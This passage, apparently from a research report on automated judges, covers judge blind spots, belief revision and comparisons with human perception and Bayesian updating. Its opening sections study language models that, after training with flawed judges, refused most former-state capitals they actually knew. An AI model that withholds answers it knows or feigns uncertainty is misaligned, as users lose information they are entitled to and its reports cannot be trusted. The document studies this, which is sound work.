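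The concentration on former states is better evidence of a shared blind spot. Twelve right answers in the training set concerned the capitals of former states, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. After training with this panel, one model refused 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and the other refused 95 percent. None of these capitals had appeared in the training questions. Most of the judges shared the same doubt, so voting could not remove it, and their low disagreement would have made the rejections look safe.

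To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve training answers. The table shows how many of the other former-state capitals each model then refused.

| Training answers rejected | Refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| All 12 | 97% | 76% |

The copied judge's other rejections probably explain why refusals did not start at zero. The models still answered questions about present-day capitals throughout. They also refused more than the judges that trained them would have. With judges at the strict threshold, Llama refused 62 to 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

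The models still knew most of the facts they refused to give. With the words "I don't know" blocked, Llama gave the right capital for 95 percent of the questions it had refused. A model can therefore report uncertainty because a judge rewarded it for doing so. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, since models trained with equally frequent random rejections refused about as many known answers, though the refusals were spread over different subjects.

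Agreement among a model's own samples was a better training signal in this experiment. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the model before training. They then rewarded the model for giving the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, or for abstaining if fewer did. This worked almost as well as training with an answer key, and the models abstained on only 9 to 11 percent of the questions about former-state capitals that they could name before training.

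The same level of agreement did not always correspond to the same accuracy. Depending on the model and the questions, answers were right half the time when between 8 and 23 of the 32 samples agreed, but for Qwen on one set, 29 had to agree. Developers therefore need some labelled answers to choose a cut-off. To choose a similar cut-off for revision, they would need examples of answers that had been challenged with counter-evidence.

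### Supplying the counter-evidence

A direct way to check whether confidence predicts revision is to give the judge counter-evidence of known strength, such as failed program tests, and measure how often it changes its verdict. A developer could record the judge's probability that each of several hundred answers is right, then add to each answer one failed test that is four times as likely to occur if the answer is wrong as if it is right. An ideal judge would reverse every "right" verdict that started below 80 percent and keep the rest.

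Plotting the share of reversals against the starting probability would show whether confidence predicts revision for this judge. If the share dropped at a starting probability near 80 percent, confidence would predict revision and the judge would be weighing the test properly. A drop near 60 percent would mean that the judge underweights the test, and a flat line would mean that starting confidence does not predict revision.

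The comparison needs a control in which the judge gets no new evidence. When Jawaid and colleagues asked only for a final answer, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 13 percent of its right answers and Claude Opus 5 abandoned none. Without that control, GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary instability would have looked like a response to the other models. The comparison also needs exact answers, because without them a developer can't tell corrections from mistakes.

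Measures of uncertainty could still reduce the number of verdicts that need to be challenged. A developer could challenge a sample of verdicts, check whether margin, entropy or panel disagreement predicted the reversals, and use whichever did to choose the next verdicts to challenge. The sample should include verdicts on which the judge is nearly certain and the panel agrees, because a check limited to doubtful cases would have missed both Qwen3-8B's answer about cholesterol and the panel's rejections of former capitals.

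## Comparison with human perception

People also hold on to first interpretations, even when they are only trying to recognise a blurred picture. The argument for trapped priors drew on this tendency, starting from the idea that perception combines input with expectation. Experiments with blurred and ambiguous pictures measure how long people's first interpretations last. Researchers have recently shown ambiguous pictures to general-purpose multimodal models too, which process both images and text. A separate experiment used ordinary pictures to test how late in an image classifier's computation researchers could still undo the effect of a misleading cue. None of these systems was a deployed reward model, so the findings apply most directly to automated judges that take images as input.

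### Pictures that come slowly into focus

In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed viewers eight colour slides that came gradually into focus. Each slide began at one of three degrees of blur and took 13, 35 or 122 seconds to sharpen (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Object Recognition’s Garden Path*). Bruner and Potter stopped before full focus, when most people would still fail to recognise the picture, and asked the viewers what it showed. The more blurred the slide had been at the start, the less likely viewers were to recognise it at the end. Viewing time also made a difference. Rohrlich and colleagues give an effect size (eta squared) of 0.78, which means that the viewing conditions accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in the results.

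This counts as resistance when compared with how a good reasoner would update. A blurred picture contains almost no information that a sharper version lacks, so a good reasoner could ignore the blurred views once the sharper one arrived and do as well as someone who had never seen them. Bruner and Potter thought their viewers had formed a hypothesis from the blur and kept it because nothing obviously contradicted it.

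Rohrlich and colleagues found the same delay with printed line drawings. The sharpest version of each drawing was still slightly blurred and was meant to be recognisable to 90 percent of people who saw no other version. Forty students saw some drawings only in that version and others after one to four blurrier versions. Each version stayed in view for 15 seconds, so the students had equal time with the sharpest one in every condition. In further experiments, a blurred view lasting a tenth of a second was enough to delay recognition, and the delay persisted when at least 105 seconds of other material separated the views.

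Their explanation is that the blur leads viewers to divide up the scene wrongly. In an earlier study, viewers of a blurred photograph of a black puppy mistook the shadow beneath it for part of its body and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Giving up one guess doesn't help much, because any other guess based on the same outline will also be wrong.

A 1991 experiment by Snodgrass and Hirshman produced a result that fits this explanation. They told viewers after each guess whether it was right, which should have shortened the delay if viewers were only waiting for a contradiction. The delay did not shrink significantly. But the experiment used pictures with pieces missing instead of blurred ones, and Rohrlich and colleagues found no significant delay with such pictures, so the feedback test would need repeating with blurred pictures.

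The puppy is a visual case of a missing hypothesis, and an experiment with trick playing cards suggests that naming the hypothesis helps only somewhat. According to *Perception*, a chapter Richards Heuer wrote for intelligence analysts, people got better at identifying red spades and black hearts once they knew such cards existed, but they were still slower and less accurate than with normal cards. Some of that difference may come from practice, since most people have handled normal cards for years.

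### Switching points in two directions

Hysteresis requires the switching point to differ by direction, so a delay in one direction does not establish it. Bruner and Potter came close to testing this. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) reports that some of their viewers watched pictures clear from extreme to moderate blur, while others watched them go from moderate to extreme blur. The first group recognised the pictures far less often, but this comparison does not show the level of blur at which viewers changed their minds.

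Bernstein and colleagues measured that level in adults and in children aged three to five. They prepared 30 versions of each drawing, from clear to unrecognisable, by blurring, shrinking or cropping it, or by adding visual noise. When the drawing became gradually clearer, viewers named the object once they could. When it started clear and got worse, they indicated when they could no longer identify the object.

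Suppose level 30 is the most degraded. A child might first recognise a shoe at level 12 as the drawing clears, but claim to recognise it until level 20 as the drawing degrades. Between those levels, the child's answer depends on whether the drawing is clearing or degrading. Children, but not adults, showed this kind of gap, claiming to recognise objects at levels where they could not have identified them unaided.

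The children's gap may also come from reasonable use of information, since a child who has just seen a clear shoe knows more than one who has seen only noise and can use that knowledge to interpret a poor image. Bernstein and colleagues think instead that young children cannot set aside what they know when they judge what they see. A stricter test would gradually turn one object into another and back, so that viewers would have reason to change their answer in both directions.

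Adults did show the one-directional delay in another experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. People needed a clearer image to recognise drawings that began very degraded than drawings that began moderately degraded. This held on average in all four age groups and for all four kinds of degradation. However, the researchers set total viewing time at 18 seconds in both conditions, so each version stayed on screen twice as long in the moderate condition. That extra time may explain some of the moderate condition's advantage, a possibility that Rohrlich's design rules out.

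### Images that change without new evidence

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube, and either of two faces can appear to be in front. As people keep looking at it, the face that appears in front switches back and forth, although the drawing doesn't change. Psychologists call such images bistable. A similar alternation, binocular rivalry, occurs when each eye sees a different pattern.

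This alternation is not revision in the sense of the odds rule, because the drawing supports both readings equally and a second look adds no information that could favour one. When the cube flips, the percept changes, meaning the way the drawing looks at that moment, but the viewer may believe throughout that the drawing allows both readings. Bruner and Potter's slides, by contrast, did become better evidence, so viewers who kept their first interpretation were making a mistake.

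*Short Term Synaptic Depression Improves Information Transfer in Perceptual Multistability* (Kilpatrick, 2012) analyses a mathematical model of the alternation. Two groups of neurons each respond to one reading, and the active group inhibits the other. With nothing else in the model, the group that became active first would stay active indefinitely. Random fluctuations can cause a switch, and so can fatigue in the connections through which the active group inhibits the other.

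Let q be the strength of those connections, which is 1 when they are fully rested. While the group is active, q falls towards

1 / (1 + β)

where β sets how strongly activity depletes the connections. If β is 1, the limit is 0.5. Now suppose that each group receives an input of 1.1, and is active when its input minus the inhibition is above 0.5. At first the inhibition is 1, which leaves the silent group with 0.1. Once q falls below 0.6, the silent group has more than 0.5 left, so it becomes active and suppresses the other, whose connections then recover. If the connections never tired, the inhibition would stay at 1 and the viewer would see only one reading.

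The timing of real switches suggests that fatigue, or some other slow process, contributes to them. The periods people report cluster around a longer typical duration, whereas very short periods would be the most common if random fluctuations alone caused the switches. When there are three possible readings, the next one also depends on the previous switch, which Kilpatrick takes as further evidence that the process has a memory.

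### Duck or rabbit in multimodal models

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (September 2026), Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues tested whether multimodal models treat bistable images as people do. They used the duck-rabbit, a drawing in which the duck's beak doubles as the rabbit's ears. Because models may have memorised this famous image, they also generated 50 new pictures designed to change from one animal to the other when rotated. They studied five models from the LLaVA family in depth and ran shorter checks on four others.

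The researchers first tested whether cues shift the reported interpretation. They asked each model to list every animal in the image, began its answer with "I see a", and measured the probabilities of the next word. All five LLaVA models favoured the duck at first, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable than the duck. For 37 to 44 of the generated pictures, depending on the model, the favoured animal also switched at a particular angle. A red circle near the beak raised the probability of duck words, and one near the rabbit's mouth raised that of rabbit words. These regions roughly match where people look when they report each animal.

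Hints in the prompt worked too. "It's Easter" made the rabbit more probable, as it does for people, and so did "It starts with 'r'". The same hints had almost no effect on a picture that showed only a duck. This is roughly what the odds rule requires. A hint with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise even odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent, but if the picture alone gives odds of 10,000 to 1 for a duck, the hint should lower them only to 1,000 to 1.

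The second question was whether a model commits to one interpretation. The researchers searched for LLaVA-1.5-7B's most probable continuations of the answer. Near the angle where duck and rabbit were equally likely, continuations that named more than one animal had only about 10 percent of the probability. For pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, such continuations had at least 98 percent. The model could therefore list two animals, but usually named one when the image was ambiguous.

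The models may name one animal because they count one object. When asked for the number of objects, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the ambiguous pictures and "2" for the side-by-side ones. But another image shows either a raven or a bear, depending on what the viewer takes as background, and three models were less sure that it contained one object. These three gave 43 to 51 percent of the probability to answers that named both animals. The two models that were confident of one object named only one animal.

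To test for a causal link, the researchers replaced small parts of a model's internal representation of an ambiguous picture with parts of its representation of a side-by-side picture. A few replacements made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". This is better evidence than the correlation, although the detailed analysis covered only one model.

These similarities are in what people and models report. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test switching over time, the best-known feature of bistable perception. Each model encoded a fixed image and wrote one answer. They add that a different answer after a new prompt or random sampling would not by itself count as human-like switching.

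### Two readings inside, one in the caption

A model that names only a duck may still represent the rabbit internally. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (June 2026), Agate looked for both readings in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The model's vision part turns the image into numerical representations, which its language part uses to write the caption.

Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. For each pair of readings, such as duck and rabbit, he selected 15 features that responded to clear pictures of one and 15 that responded to clear pictures of the other. For 50 of 69 ambiguous images, both sets were active in the model's vision part. Both sets were active for all 12 duck-rabbits, even though the model's captions favoured the duck.

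The overall figure of 50 out of 69 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the threshold for "active" was low. Rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level on clear pictures of ducks, and by definition up to half of those pictures exceed that level. The result for images that could show a face or a vase, 7 out of 16, is therefore no more than chance might produce. The results for the duck-rabbits (12 out of 12) and the Necker cubes (13 out of 14) are much stronger evidence that both readings were present.

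Agate then steered the vision part towards the reading that the caption had left out. Before steering, 11 of the 12 duck-rabbit captions mentioned a duck. At the strongest setting, 4 of the 12 mentioned a rabbit, and the text was still fluent. For seven images that could show a young or an old woman, no setting produced a caption that specified either, though the captions changed in other ways, such as by mentioning a large, flowing hair accessory. He concludes that the model settles on a reading in the language part.

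The conclusion is plausible but rests on one model and one autoencoder, and Agate did not compare the chosen features with random ones. The failure with the young and old women could also mean that the steering direction captured hair and hats but not age.

The prompt had a clearer effect. When the model captioned ten images, including three Necker cubes, it almost always chose neither reading and wrote something like "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When the question offered two options, the model chose one for all ten. An automated judge may similarly describe a screenshot without mentioning something that its vision component has represented. A developer should ask the judge directly about an error message before concluding that it missed the message.

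### Evidence lock-in within one pass

A visual cue can seem to keep affecting an image classifier after someone has removed it. Wang and Lu (2026, *Inference Dynamics*) studied misleading backgrounds and objects, such as water behind a bird that the classifier uses to guess the bird's type. They asked how deep in the network they could still undo a cue's effect.

They first ran the classifier on the original image and on a copy without the cue. They then repeated the first run but, at one chosen layer, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. The remaining layers finished the computation as usual. The measure of withdrawability at that layer is

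W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Each score is for the class that the classifier first predicted. Suppose the score is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W is 2.7 / 3, or 0.9, and the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.1. Evidence lock-in begins at the first layer where W falls below a chosen threshold and stays below it for several layers.

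Wang and Lu tested two common designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on two sets of images. They found lock-in for 86 to 93 percent of the cues that had affected a prediction, typically beginning 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network. In most cases, the cue's influence had begun to spread to other locations before W fell. Corrections made before lock-in raised accuracy on the group of images where the classifier was least accurate by 6.1 to 8.6 points more than later corrections did.

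Lock-in means only that changing the cue's original location no longer removes the cue's effect. As the researchers point out, it does not mean that the effect is irreversible. For ViT-B/16, some lock-in probably follows from the design. Classifiers of this type usually compute their answer from a global token, which gathers information from the whole image, and the replacement never includes this token. By the last layer, changing anything else has no effect on the answer. ResNet-50 averages over all locations before producing its answer, so its lock-in is more informative.

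Lock-in also differs from the persistence that Bruner and Potter found, in which viewers still failed to recognise a picture after it became clearer. A classifier carries nothing over from one image to the next, so if it receives the picture without the cue, it immediately gives the cue-free score, which the formula for W depends on. The cue "persists" only when researchers change part of a computation that began with the original image.

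### Memory, switching, feedback and search

The table compares people with the two kinds of model. "Measured" means an experiment tested the property, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the system is built or is an interpretation of indirect evidence.

| Property | People | Image classifiers | Multimodal models such as LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between inputs | Measured: a blurred view delays recognition after at least 105 seconds | Inferred: none while the weights stay fixed | Inferred: none, apart from material still in the prompt |
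| Spontaneous switching | Measured: readings alternate while the image stays the same | Inferred: none, since the same image gives the same scores | Not tested; inferred: sampling can vary the answer, but without fatigue |
| Feedback within a single view | Inferred: masking removes the delay after brief views | Inferred: none, since each layer runs once | Inferred: none from the prompt to the vision part, though written words affect later ones |
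| Active search for evidence | Measured: eye movements go with the reported reading | Inferred: none | Inferred: none in the models tested |

Memory matters most for judges. A judge that receives a blurred screenshot in one prompt and a sharp one in a fresh prompt cannot carry over its first interpretation. It might do so if the same conversation contains both screenshots and its first description. Kumaran and colleagues found that a language model stuck to its earlier answer when that answer was visible but not when it was hidden, though they used text questions. A version of Bruner and Potter's experiment would compare a judge's accuracy on a sharp screenshot alone with its accuracy after several blurred ones in the same conversation. A developer can remove the blurred screenshots from the judge's context by starting a new prompt, but no one could have removed Rohrlich's students' memory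 of the blurred drawings.

Models do not switch readings spontaneously, so more time with the same image does not give them a second reading to consider. Asking again with random sampling may produce one, but each sample starts from the same probabilities, however often the model has already given the favoured answer. In Kilpatrick's model of human perception, by contrast, a reading weakens the longer it dominates, so someone who has stared at the duck for a while is likely to see the rabbit soon, without any hint.

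The evidence for feedback in people is indirect. When Rohrlich and colleagues followed a brief blurred view with a mask, a second image that disrupts processing of the first, the blurred view no longer delayed recognition. They conclude that higher areas of the brain normally send the mistaken interpretation back to lower ones, where it affects how the next view looks. In LLaVA, the vision part does not receive the prompt, so a hint about Easter cannot change how it encodes the picture. The hint could still change which parts of the encoded picture the language part uses. Takatsuki and colleagues measured this in one model and found that it explained only about 3 percent of the effect of hints. Most of the effect came from how the model processed the text itself.

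People can also look for more evidence by moving their eyes or walking closer. The models in these experiments received one fixed image, but Takatsuki and colleagues note that some newer models can crop or zoom in on an image, and suggest testing those for switching. Zooming in would help a judge that cannot read a small error message, but it would not guarantee a better verdict, because a judge that already favours one reading might inspect only the parts that support it. In people, too, it is unclear whether looking at the beak makes them see a duck or the reverse.

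## Comparison with human belief updating

A blurred slide can mislead people before they start to reason about it. When people have time to think and can state their opinion as a probability, psychologists can compare their revisions directly with Bayes' theorem. People revise too little in some tasks and too much in others. Matching human performance is therefore an unclear target for an evaluator, even though developers use evaluators largely to replace human raters. The human experiments also suggest why beliefs persist, but only some of those causes could operate in a language model.

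### Chips from two bags

In the 1960s psychologists used urn problems to study how people revise their beliefs. A summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, describes one. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag and draws twelve chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at about 70 percent.

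Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds for the mostly red bag are

(7/3)⁴ = 29.6 to 1

This is a probability of 97 percent. An answer of 70 percent means odds of 7:3, which is what a single red chip would justify. People moved only a quarter as far in log odds as they should have. In Hyland and Albarracin's rule, that is a conservatism parameter of 4, slightly worse than that of the judge that moved only from 19:1 to 12:1.

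The psychologist Ward Edwards used the term conservatism for people's tendency to revise their opinions too little in response to evidence. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, online edition 2013), he wrote that opinions change in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to what Bayes' theorem requires, but that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. He thought the main cause was that people understand what each observation shows but combine the observations badly.

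The size of the shortfall depends on how strong each piece of evidence is. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which conservatism decreased when each piece of data was weaker evidence, but stayed the same when the prior probabilities or the amount of data changed. A single conservatism parameter therefore cannot describe even the same people when the strength of the evidence varies.

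### Strength and weight

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation that covers both overconfidence and conservatism. According to the summary in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), people attend to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and pay too little attention to its weight, meaning how credible or plentiful it is. For example, they notice how warm a letter of recommendation is but think too little about whether its writer is reliable. They become overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when the reverse is true.

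In the two-bag example, the odds depend only on how many more reds than blues are drawn, so a sample with high strength and low weight can justify the same belief as one with low strength and high weight.

| Chips drawn | Share that are red | Probability of the mostly red bag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 0 blue | 100% | 70% |
| 4 red, 0 blue | 100% | 97% |
| 8 red, 4 blue | 67% | 97% |
| 52 red, 48 blue | 52% | 97% |

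Someone who relies mainly on the share of red chips will be too confident after one chip and not confident enough after a hundred. This may partly explain the conservative answers in Edwards's problem, since eight out of twelve doesn't look like an overwhelming majority. Griffin and Tversky found the predicted pattern in a task like this, with sample proportion as strength and sample size as weight. They also found it in answers to general knowledge questions and in people's predictions of their own and others' behaviour.

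### Ignored base rates and irrelevant clues

People can also make the opposite mistake and give the prior too little weight. Suppose 15 percent of people have a disease, and a test gives the right result 80 percent of the time whether or not someone has it. A positive result multiplies the prior odds of 0.15/0.85 by 4, which gives a 41 percent chance of disease. Many people, including doctors, put the chance at 80 percent because they ignore how common the disease is, known as the base rate.

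In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) gave people the same neutrally worded base-rate problem 200 times and showed them the true outcome after each round. More than half of the first answers ignored the base rate completely. The average answer after a positive signal started at 64 percent and fell only to 54 percent by the last round. Knowing the base rate and the signal's accuracy left people further from the right answer. Another group, which was told neither and had to rely on the results alone, ended at an average of 46 percent.

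About 58 of the 200 rounds should bring a positive signal, and about 24 of those signals should be right. If the first answer counted as w observations, the average would end at 54 percent when

(0.64w + 24) / (w + 58) = 0.54

This gives a weight of about 73 observations to an answer people produced without seeing any results. The figure is an average, and individuals may have differed widely.

Confidence in the first answer was a large part of the problem. When Esponda and colleagues told people after the first round that their answer was wrong, without changing the later feedback, their average answer ended at 42 percent. By the same calculation, the first answer now carried only as much weight as about two observations.

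Inattention contributed about as much. In a version that let people lock in their answer for all remaining rounds, only half of those who knew the base rate and the signal's accuracy chose to see more than 20 results, compared with 94 percent of those who didn't. Showing people a running table of how often each signal had been right brought the average down to 44 percent, although they could have counted this themselves.

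Some people revise their beliefs when they have no reason to. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants repeatedly estimated which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect, while others gave details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty (a likelihood ratio of 1). For one comparison group, a message saying there was no new information replaced those details. Another group faced the same problem with coloured balls instead of a story.

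| Version | Average change after an irrelevant signal | Participants who tended to reset to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
| Coloured balls | 10.3 points | 21.6% |
| Story with "no information" messages | 5.1 points | 8.9% |

An irrelevant clue should not change the odds for a participant who has reached 9 to 1 against one suspect. Yet people reset to 50 percent, discarding everything they had learned, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. They also overreacted to clues that did name a suspect, the reverse of what Edwards reported, and showed some confirmation bias. Albertazzi and colleagues note that earlier urn experiments gave conflicting results on whether irrelevant draws pull people towards 50 percent, so the size of the effect probably depends on details of the task.

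### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

How much a piece of evidence should change a belief is often debatable, but the answer is clearer when all the evidence turns out to be invented: the belief should go back to what it was before. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether this happens, using a question on which few people have firm views, whether people who take risks make better firefighters.

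In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. For half the students, the successful one preferred risky choices, and for the other half he preferred cautious ones. Some students then learned that the researchers had made up both cases and assigned them at random. Before learning this, some of them had written an explanation of the relationship they saw. Finally, all the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make the risky choice in five new situations. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

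| Condition | Cases favoured risk | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the relationship, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told without having explained | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap should have been close to zero once the students knew that the cases were invented, but 45 percent of it remained, and 84 percent remained among students who had written an explanation. Each group had only ten students, so these percentages are rough, but the first experiment also found that beliefs persisted.

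The students seem to have believed the correction. In interviews afterwards, all could describe it and none doubted it. Several warned that the experiment would fail, because nobody could be persuaded of the opposite relationship. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation becomes independent of the cases that prompted it. Once a student has reasoned that firefighters must take risks to save lives, the argument still seems sound after the example is discredited.

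Keeping a belief after the example behind it is discredited can be reasonable, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, because a bad example may lead someone to notice a real cause. But the same procedure led two randomly chosen groups of students to opposite conclusions, which cannot both be right. The students had probably thought of reasons on only one side, and a fair search would have found reasons on the other.

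Persistence is weaker than backfire, in which a correction strengthens the belief it contradicts. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported backfire among conservatives, who became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it did not. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested for backfire on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and no correction produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even on divisive subjects. The firefighter experiments are consistent with this, since the correction weakened the students' beliefs without removing them. Trapped priors that grow stronger on contrary evidence therefore seem uncommon in people, at least for factual claims about politics.

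### Whether human belief is Bayesian at all

Errors like these could be the faults of a mind that approximates Bayes' theorem, or signs that the mind works in some other way. Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues for the second view. He rejects the claim that all mental processes approximate the theorem, which he calls imperial Bayesianism, but leaves open whether some do.

A list of human mistakes would not settle whether people update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Defenders of that view can reply that limited memory or distraction interferes with an otherwise sound process, or that the mind approximates exact updating by considering only a few sampled possibilities. People also succeed in some experiments at tasks they fail in others. College students sometimes ignore base rates, for example, but four-year-olds have used them. Mandelbaum therefore looks for a process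 that violates the theorem even when it is working as it should.

He considers three kinds of evidence. The first is failure to learn. For example, rats readily connect a taste with nausea but cannot connect it with an electric shock, which Bayesians can explain with strong innate priors. The second is the persistence of beliefs about firefighters after debriefing. He finds this harder to explain, because evolution is unlikely to have supplied a prior about firefighters. The third, which he regards as the most serious problem, is beliefs that grow stronger when people meet contrary evidence.

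Wood and Porter's result, published a year later, weakens the political examples of that last kind. A Bayesian can explain persistence using Anderson and colleagues' own caveat that the students had acquired new reasons. Mandelbaum instead proposes that belief revision works like an immune system, protecting the mind from harmful information. That account suits beliefs people care about, but it fits the students' beliefs about what makes a good firefighter less well, because few students have much at stake in the question.

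The dispute is about how people reason. The theorem can still serve as a standard for evaluators, since a judge can meet it by any method that gives the correct odds.

### When repeating a choice pays

Some perseveration may also be useful. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two options with different chances of a reward. They use "hysteresis" broadly, for repeating past choices more often than the results justify. Their agents could do this in two ways. With a positivity bias, an agent learns more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments. With perseveration, it favours whatever it has chosen often, regardless of the results:

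chance of choosing A = sigmoid(β × difference in value + φ × difference in habit)

If the two options have the same value but habit scores of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, an agent with φ = 2 chooses A 77 percent of the time.

Hoxha and colleagues let populations of 1,000 agents evolve for 200 generations. In each generation, the least accurate 5 percent left no descendants and the most accurate 5 percent left two each. In environments where the better option never switched during a learning period, a positivity bias evolved almost every time. The exception was an environment where the two options gave rewards 45 and 95 percent of the time. Losses there were rare and therefore informative, and in most runs the agents evolved to learn more from losses.

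Perseveration evolved less reliably. It tended to appear when one option was much better, when rewards were common, or when the agents had 80 trials to learn about each pair. By then an agent had probably found the better option, so an occasional loss was mostly bad luck. When the options were nearly equal or the agents had only five trials, they evolved a tendency to alternate instead.

These results show that perseveration can be beneficial, but not that people evolved it for this reason. In the two-planet game, DeepSeek-V3.2 learned heavily from wins and hardly at all from losses. That bias would have helped in many of Hoxha and colleagues' stable environments, but it hurt performance in this game because the better planet kept changing.

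### Similar behaviour with different causes

Language models look most like people when they stick with an earlier choice. Hoxha and colleagues cite an analysis of nine datasets that found both positivity bias and perseveration in people. Gemma, however, stuck with its answer only while that answer was visible and presented as its own, whereas the students' persistence did not depend on a visible commitment. Anderson and colleagues considered whether the students were just being consistent with a written statement they had made before the correction, and pointed to an earlier study in which beliefs persisted even though nobody had asked for such a statement.

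Researchers could run the firefighter experiment on an automated judge to separate these causes. The judge would read two invented cases, explain the pattern and then be told that the cases were false. In one condition its explanation would remain in the conversation, and in another the researchers would delete it. If the belief survived only when the explanation remained, the written explanation would be causing it to persist.

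People and models both respond to being told they are wrong, but in different ways. In Esponda and colleagues' experiment, people were truthfully told they were wrong but not given the right answer, and they then learned more from the results that followed. Gemma received advice that named an answer, and it immediately changed its judgement far too much. A change of mind after criticism can therefore come from a closer look at the evidence or from deference.

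The form of the evidence affects both people's and language models' judgements. Irrelevant details disrupted people's judgements more when presented as clues in a story than as coloured balls, and many language models weighted coin tosses differently when they were listed than when they were summarised. A model that uses only the share of heads, and not the number of tosses, resembles people who attend more to the strength of evidence than to its weight. The causes may differ, however, because a table of results helped people partly by saving them the effort of counting, whereas a summary made some models' estimates harder to change.

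The evidence that people defend beliefs to protect their self-image is weaker than it seems, though they may do so. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told students that they had succeeded or failed at a new task, then revealed that the feedback had been random. The feedback still influenced the students' opinions of their own ability. Anderson and colleagues report that this happened after both success and failure, and that people who had only watched also kept their impressions. Protecting one's self-image explains neither result, so it would be rash to attribute a model's preference for its own answers to self-regard. The model may have learned from human writing that speakers usually stand by what they have said.

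A student still holds the firefighter theory after leaving the laboratory, but a judge model with frozen weights does not carry it over to the next prompt. Reward models are more like the student. If a developer discovers that someone fabricated a batch of preference labels, deleting the batch does not undo what the reward model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain from the weights the model had before it was trained on that batch.

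Human errors could also enter a reward model through honest labels, although labels that record only a choice would filter some of them out. A person who gives the mostly red bag a 70 percent chance and one who gives it 97 percent will both pick it, so their labels would not show conservatism. If labellers instead picked each bag with a probability equal to their confidence in it, the reward model would learn the first person's odds of 7 to 3. Base-rate neglect is more likely to reach the reward model in either case, because it can move a probability from 41 to 80 percent and reverse the choice.

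Correction has limits in both people and trained judges. When Esponda and colleagues changed the base rate and the signal's accuracy at the end of the experiment, people who had known the original figures gave better answers than people who had learned from results alone. The second group had learned the right number for one problem but not how to use a base rate. Singh and colleagues' judges also did better on familiar problems than on new ones. But people limited their own learning when they stopped looking at the results. A reward model in ordinary training cannot do this, because its developers choose which labels it sees and when training stops.
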